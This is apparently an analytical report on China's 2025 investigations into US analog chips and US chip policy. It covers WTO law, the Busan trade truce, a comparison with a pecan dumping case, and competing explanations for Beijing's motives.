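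The procedural complaint is weak against the tariffs. US law requires USTR to seek consultations with the foreign government and invite public comments in a Section 301 case, and the recent case on Chinese chips took a year. Canada had followed no comparable process. The complaint is stronger against the export controls, because the Commerce Department can put these rules into force before hearing from the public. It can also impose a licence requirement by sending a private notification letter to a particular supplier, and a Chinese customer may not learn of the letter until its order fails to arrive. The use of such letters is why MOFCOM's announcement mentions them as well as published rules.

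The tariffs are the clearest case of discrimination, since they apply to Chinese goods because they are Chinese. The export controls are a less clear case. MOFCOM cited rules issued in October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025. One of the January 2025 rules would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world, and the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. The controls are still far stricter for China than for US allies. The CHIPS Act conditions are the hardest to call a prohibition, because a company can avoid them by declining the subsidy.

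If MOFCOM applied the Canadian test the same way, it would almost certainly find that at least the tariffs and the main export controls are discriminatory.

### World Trade Organization rules and national security

MOFCOM accuses the United States of seriously violating WTO rules, but it did not say which rules when it opened the case. *Probe into U.S. practices aims for fairness* (Lan, 2025), a commentary in the state-run Beijing Review, repeats the charge without identifying the rules. Commenters in the Canadian case, however, cited the most-favoured-nation rule, under which a WTO member must normally offer all other members the same tariff, and the maximum tariff rates that each member has promised to respect. Another WTO rule, which generally forbids export bans and restrictions, is more relevant to US chip controls.

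China's legal case is strongest on the tariffs. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that the Section 301 tariffs it examined broke the first two rules. It rejected the US defence that the tariffs protected public morals against unfair Chinese practices such as technology theft. The US appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body had lacked enough members to hear cases since 2019 because the US had blocked new appointments. The ruling therefore never became binding.

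The export controls are a closer question. China filed a WTO complaint against them in December 2022, and the US replied that the WTO was not the place to settle matters of national security. WTO rules allow a member to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including when the action concerns supplies for a military establishment or is taken during an "emergency in international relations". The US says each country decides for itself when this exception applies, but WTO panels have held that they can check whether the required circumstances exist. In 2022, one panel rejected the US security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium.

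The US would have a better argument on advanced chips than it had on steel. The same processors that train commercial AI models can be used to design weapons or analyse intelligence, and a seller has little control over what a buyer does with them. China replies that almost any modern technology has some military use, so such a broad exception could excuse restrictions on an entire industry. Both points have merit, and they suggest that the defence is more convincing for the most powerful chips than for ordinary commercial ones.

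China's law has also moved towards the American position. The revised Article 19 permits "any necessary measures" on trade in goods and technology during "other emergencies in international relations", a phrase that closely follows the WTO exception. Covington notes that the law does not define such an emergency.

The most serious objection to the investigation is that China is judging its own complaint. MOFCOM chose the measures to investigate, gathers the evidence and decides whether they are discriminatory, while also negotiating with Washington over the same measures. On the day it opened the case, MOFCOM also condemned US policy and promised a response. Lan called the investigation a "reciprocal countermeasure" to the previous day's Entity List additions, a term that fits retaliation better than an inquiry. WTO members have also agreed to settle complaints about breaches of WTO rules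 through the WTO's dispute system. If China raised tariffs only on American goods, it would face the same most-favoured-nation objection it makes against the US.

China can reply that the US has done the same thing for decades under Section 301, with USTR as both investigator and judge. Covington likens the powers in China's revised law to that process. China can also argue that it did try the WTO, where it won on the tariffs but gained nothing. These replies help explain why China acted alone, but MOFCOM is still not an impartial judge.

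Washington therefore had a difficult choice about whether to take part. Taking part would have lent the process some legitimacy, but staying out could also have hurt the US. When Canada stayed out of an earlier investigation, MOFCOM heard only from the Chinese side and then cited Canada's absence among its reasons for retaliating.

### What China could do

In its ruling on Canada, MOFCOM listed higher tariffs, limits on imports or exports, restrictions on trade in services, and other measures as possible responses. China could put duties on US farm goods, as it did with Canadian ones, or restrict exports that American manufacturers need. Limiting purchases of American chips would respond more directly to the US measures, but it would also hurt Chinese companies that depend on those chips.

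蒋 and colleagues expect the findings to be useful even if China does not retaliate immediately. They suggest that MOFCOM could use them to support a future list of countermeasures on chips, that Chinese companies could use the evidence in American lawsuits, and that China could use it in WTO complaints.

They also argue that the Canadian case deterred the EU and Japan, which they say put off planned measures against China after the ruling. The law firm names no measure that either postponed, and the EU kept the duties it had imposed on Chinese electric cars in October 2024. Canada itself was not deterred at first. In July 2025, four months after the Chinese duties began, it announced new tariffs on imports containing Chinese steel.

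## What became of the two investigations, and what were they for?

Neither investigation has a known outcome. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026, mostly in Chinese, found no MOFCOM notice terminating, suspending, extending or deciding either case. The searches did not cover the case files on MOFCOM's trade remedy site, so the ministry may have published a notice that the press did not report. The White House announced in November 2025 that China would terminate its investigations of American chip companies, but MOFCOM's account of the same deal contains no such promise.

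### Where each case stands

The anti-dumping case reached its normal twelve-month limit on 13 September 2026, though MOFCOM could extend it to 13 March 2027 at the latest. MOFCOM's regulations require it to announce when it ends a case, and it often announces extensions too. It announced one in July 2026 for a case on Canadian pea starch (Securities Times, *商务部：延长对原产于加拿大的进口豌豆淀粉反倾销调查期限决定*, 2026) and another in September for one on pecans. An extension affecting Texas Instruments would have interested far more people than either, so it is odd that none has come to light. MOFCOM may have let the date pass without a decision, which would be irregular but would not terminate the case.

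The anti-discrimination case has no legal deadline. The usual three months ended on 13 December 2025, and by December 2026 the case had been open for almost fifteen months, while the Canadian one lasted a little over five. MOFCOM has since opened two more investigations of US policy under the Foreign Trade Law. Xinhua's *商务部：延长对美国相关做法措施贸易壁垒调查期限* (2026) reported that these began on 27 March 2026 and concern American practices that, in MOFCOM's view, disrupt global supply chains and obstruct trade in green products. In September 2026 MOFCOM extended both to 27 December 2026, citing their complexity. Both fall under separate rules on trade barriers, which set time limits, so the lack of an extension notice in the anti-discrimination case means less than it does in the anti-dumping case.

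Global Trade Alert's trade-measures database entry, *China: Initiation of antidumping investigation on certain analog IC chips from the United States* (2025), lists no revocation date. This is weak evidence that the case is still open, because the entry lists no update after the opening announcement.

### The Busan deal in two versions

Relations worsened soon after the Madrid talks. On 29 September 2025 the US announced its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. On 9 October China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan on 30 October, after their negotiators had worked out most of it in Kuala Lumpur.

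Two days later, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) stated that China "will terminate" its investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, including anti-dumping investigations. Fortune and the South China Morning Post's *Trump-Xi deal* (2025) both repeated this and attributed it to the White House, although the Post's headline used the weaker word "suspend".

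MOFCOM published its own list of outcomes, which described in some detail three exchanges on tariffs, export controls and shipping, each pairing an American step with a Chinese one. Its closest reference to the chip cases was a brief mention of consensus on "the handling of individual cases involving relevant enterprises". That phrase fits the antitrust case against Nvidia better than the anti-dumping case, which covers every American exporter of two kinds of chip, and "handling" a case does not necessarily mean ending it. On 4 November, Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, asked in its briefing *US says China will drop antitrust probes into US chip companies* (2025) whether China was really dropping even the antitrust investigations.

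China did put other parts of the deal into legal form, and quickly:

- On 5 November its Tariff Commission ended a set of retaliatory tariffs from March 2025, in Announcement No. 9, and MOFCOM changed its export-control and unreliable-entity lists, as a Shenzhen government trade bulletin reported.
- On 7 November MOFCOM and the customs authority suspended six October announcements on export controls until 10 November 2026, citing each by number in Announcement No. 70.
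- On 9 November MOFCOM suspended part of its 2024 restrictions on exporting dual-use goods to the United States, in Announcement No. 72.

None of these measures covered Announcement No. 27 or No. 50, which opened the chip cases. MOFCOM could lawfully have closed the anti-dumping case by deciding that continuing was inappropriate. Pausing it without a preliminary ruling would have been harder.

The procedure also seems to have continued after the White House statement. Companies still had four weeks to answer MOFCOM's questionnaires, and Digital Policy Alert's *China: Ministry of Commerce closes consultation on anti-dumping investigation* (2025) records that this stage closed on 28 November. However, the entry may only reflect the date MOFCOM set in October, and it does not show whether any company replied.

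The promise described in the White House fact sheet may not cover the anti-discrimination case, because it concerns investigations of companies and MOFCOM opened that case against measures of the US government. Under a broader clause in the fact sheet, China would suspend or remove all its "retaliatory non-tariff countermeasures" taken since 4 March 2025. The anti-discrimination investigation began after that date, and the Beijing Review commentary had called it a countermeasure. But an investigation restricts nothing until the government acts on its findings, so China could reasonably argue that it had nothing to suspend.

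China also had little reason to consider its complaint settled. In Busan, the US suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, but that rule had not existed when MOFCOM opened the case. The US also extended some exemptions from the Section 301 tariffs, but it kept the tariffs themselves, the main chip export controls and the CHIPS Act conditions.

### Pecans as a comparison

Twelve days after it opened the analog chip case, MOFCOM opened another anti-dumping investigation, into pecans from the United States and Mexico. The two cases began under the same regulations and with almost the same timetable.

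| | Analog chips | Pecans |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 13 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 |
| Preliminary ruling | None found | 10 August 2026 |
| Deposits from importers | None found | 17.8% to 54.3% |
| Extension | None found | Announced 10 September 2026, to 25 March 2027 |
| Covered by the White House's clause on chip investigations | Yes | No |

In its August ruling, MOFCOM found that the pecans were dumped and had caused material injury to Chinese producers, according to Xinhua's *China issues preliminary anti-dumping ruling on pecans from Mexico, U.S.* (2026). A month later it extended the investigation by six months because the case was complex, according to MLex's *China extends dumping probe into US, Mexican pecans to March 2027* (2026). The extension notice, as published by Yicai, cites the same article of the regulations that would govern an extension of the chip dumping investigation.

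The comparison shows that the truce did not stop China from pursuing anti-dumping cases against American exporters in general. It is consistent with Beijing having quietly shelved only the chip case because of Busan. Some of the difference could also have nothing to do with the truce, because calculating dumping margins for thousands of chip models, sold at very different volumes and partly through distributors, is much harder than doing so for nuts. That complexity could easily account for a late preliminary ruling, but it does not explain the missing extension notice, since complexity is the reason MOFCOM normally gives for extending a case.

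### The American chip case and the state of the truce

The United States resolved its own investigation of Chinese chips more openly. On 23 December 2025, USTR found that China's pursuit of dominance in semiconductors justified a response under Section 301 and set a new tariff on Chinese chips at 0%. The rate will rise on 23 June 2027, and USTR must announce the new rate at least 30 days beforehand, by 24 May.

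Bloomberg Government's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025) linked the tariff delay to the truce. 冯 and 张's *美国结束上届政府针对中国芯片贸易调查,未来18个月不对中国芯片加征额外关税* also cited a New York Times account of the American complaint that Chinese investment in older chips had made it hard for American factories making similar products to survive. The Jiangsu association's complaint about American analog chips is nearly the same, with the countries reversed.

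MOFCOM did not treat the zero rate as a concession. Two days later, its spokesperson He Yongqian said that unilateral US tariffs broke WTO rules, urged Washington to cancel the tariffs, and said China would take "necessary measures" if the US persisted (Zhitongcaijing, 2025). The anti-discrimination case could provide some of those measures. Announcement No. 50 covers Section 301 tariffs that the US is going to impose as well as those already imposed, so MOFCOM could include the 2027 increase without opening a new case.

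In September 2026, as Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit, Bessent announced that the two governments would extend the wider truce agreed in Busan from 10 November to 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that they were using the time to explore a larger deal. China did its part on 9 November, extending the suspension of a 24% tariff on American goods while keeping a 10% tariff in force, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026). Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, lists the other Chinese suspensions, which cover port fees, export controls on 16 American organisations and restrictions on 11 companies. Washington extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule and of its measures against Chinese shipping. Neither source lists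 the chip investigations among the measures.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They changed no tariffs, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The meeting therefore left the January expiry date unchanged.

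### Leverage, protection or retaliation?

Observers have offered three main explanations for the investigations. One is that China wanted something it could later trade away. TrendForce described the anti-dumping case as Beijing stepping up pressure on Washington before the Madrid talks.

Financial analysts paid more attention to Chinese chipmakers. Bernstein's analysts said the case would speed up the replacement of American analog chips with Chinese ones, as 陳 reported, and Wei wrote that it might restrict the leading American chipmakers' presence in the market. These forecasts don't show why the government opened the case, since Chinese companies could benefit even if it had another reason. Bernstein also called the case a sign of growing geopolitical tension.

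Sources on both sides support the third explanation, that the investigations were retaliation for US controls. The White House described the Busan deal as ending "Chinese retaliation against U.S. semiconductor manufacturers". In China, a September 2025 bulletin from Shenzhen's WTO affairs centre described the two announcements as a key signal against "trade bullying", and the Han Kun lawyers called them a two-track counterattack in the title of their client note. MOFCOM complained of American suppression of China's AI industry when it announced the anti-dumping case, as it did for the anti-discrimination case, according to SMM's *China Launches Anti-Discrimination Probe into US IC Measures* (2025). The White House had an interest in using the word "retaliation", which implies that China should drop the cases without getting anything in return. Chinese officials' remarks are better evidence,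 because they had less reason to present an anti-dumping case, which is supposed to rest on prices, as retaliation.

The petition supports the view that China was protecting its chipmakers. The Jiangsu association filed it seven weeks before the September Entity List additions, so it cannot have been a response to them, and nobody could have timed it for the Madrid trade talks. Chinese chipmakers had been complaining about American prices since at least January. But provincial industry associations in China work closely with the state, and officials may have encouraged the petition to have a case ready. The anti-discrimination case had no petition, and it does not directly help makers of interface chips.

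The 40-nanometre threshold is only weak evidence that China wanted to win sales for local producers. Catarata argued that the threshold matches what Chinese factories can already make, and a government with that aim would choose such products. But companies make most analog chips on mature processes, so the threshold probably excludes few interface or gate driver chips. A government seeking leverage could also choose this threshold, because duties on replaceable chips would hurt American suppliers more than Chinese buyers. Retaliation that matched the American controls would have targeted advanced chips, but restricting imports of those would have helped US policy.

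The launch date is the best evidence that MOFCOM was not acting only to protect domestic chipmakers. MOFCOM had until 21 September to decide on the petition, but it opened both cases on a Saturday, one day after the Entity List additions and one day before the talks. Domestic chipmakers gained nothing from that timing. The date is less useful for telling leverage from retaliation, because it fits both. MOFCOM could have drafted the anti-discrimination announcement quickly in response to the additions, but the announcement's detailed list of US measures since 2018 suggests at least some earlier preparation.

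Later events best fit the view that the investigations were meant as leverage. MOFCOM could have imposed provisional measures on American chips from 12 November 2025 if it had first made a preliminary ruling, but no such ruling is publicly known. The government gave pecan growers relief first, which it would have had little reason to do if it were intent on protecting its chipmakers. Part of the explanation may be that the chipmakers needed less help by then. In September, Texas Instruments announced its third round of price increases of 2026, after earlier rounds in March and May, according to Shanghai Securities News' *今年第三轮！模拟芯片大厂涨价* (2026). Higher American prices give Chinese competitors some of the relief they had sought from duties.

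The same silence is also hard to explain if the investigations were retaliation, because the US controls did not go away. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported new American curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. China has also retaliated during the truce without using either chip case. In August 2026 it responded to US restrictions on Chinese technology and to Washington's addition of more than 40 Chinese organisations to a forced-labour blacklist. MOFCOM tightened controls on drone exports, put more American organisations on a countermeasures list and opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers. It could have published a finding against US chip policy instead. It called its response "restrained" and accused Washington of violating the leaders' consensus, so it may have avoided the chip cases because reviving them would have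 exposed China to the same accusation.

The leverage explanation is also hard to confirm, because nobody outside the talks can say what China gained from the chip cases. The US lowered a tariff and suspended the Affiliates Rule at Busan, but China was also offering to suspend its rare earth controls, which threatened a much larger part of American industry than the chip cases did, so the investigations were probably a minor part of the exchange. If China did agree to drop the anti-dumping case, it gave up duties that Bernstein had expected to cost the American companies a low single-digit percentage of revenue at most.
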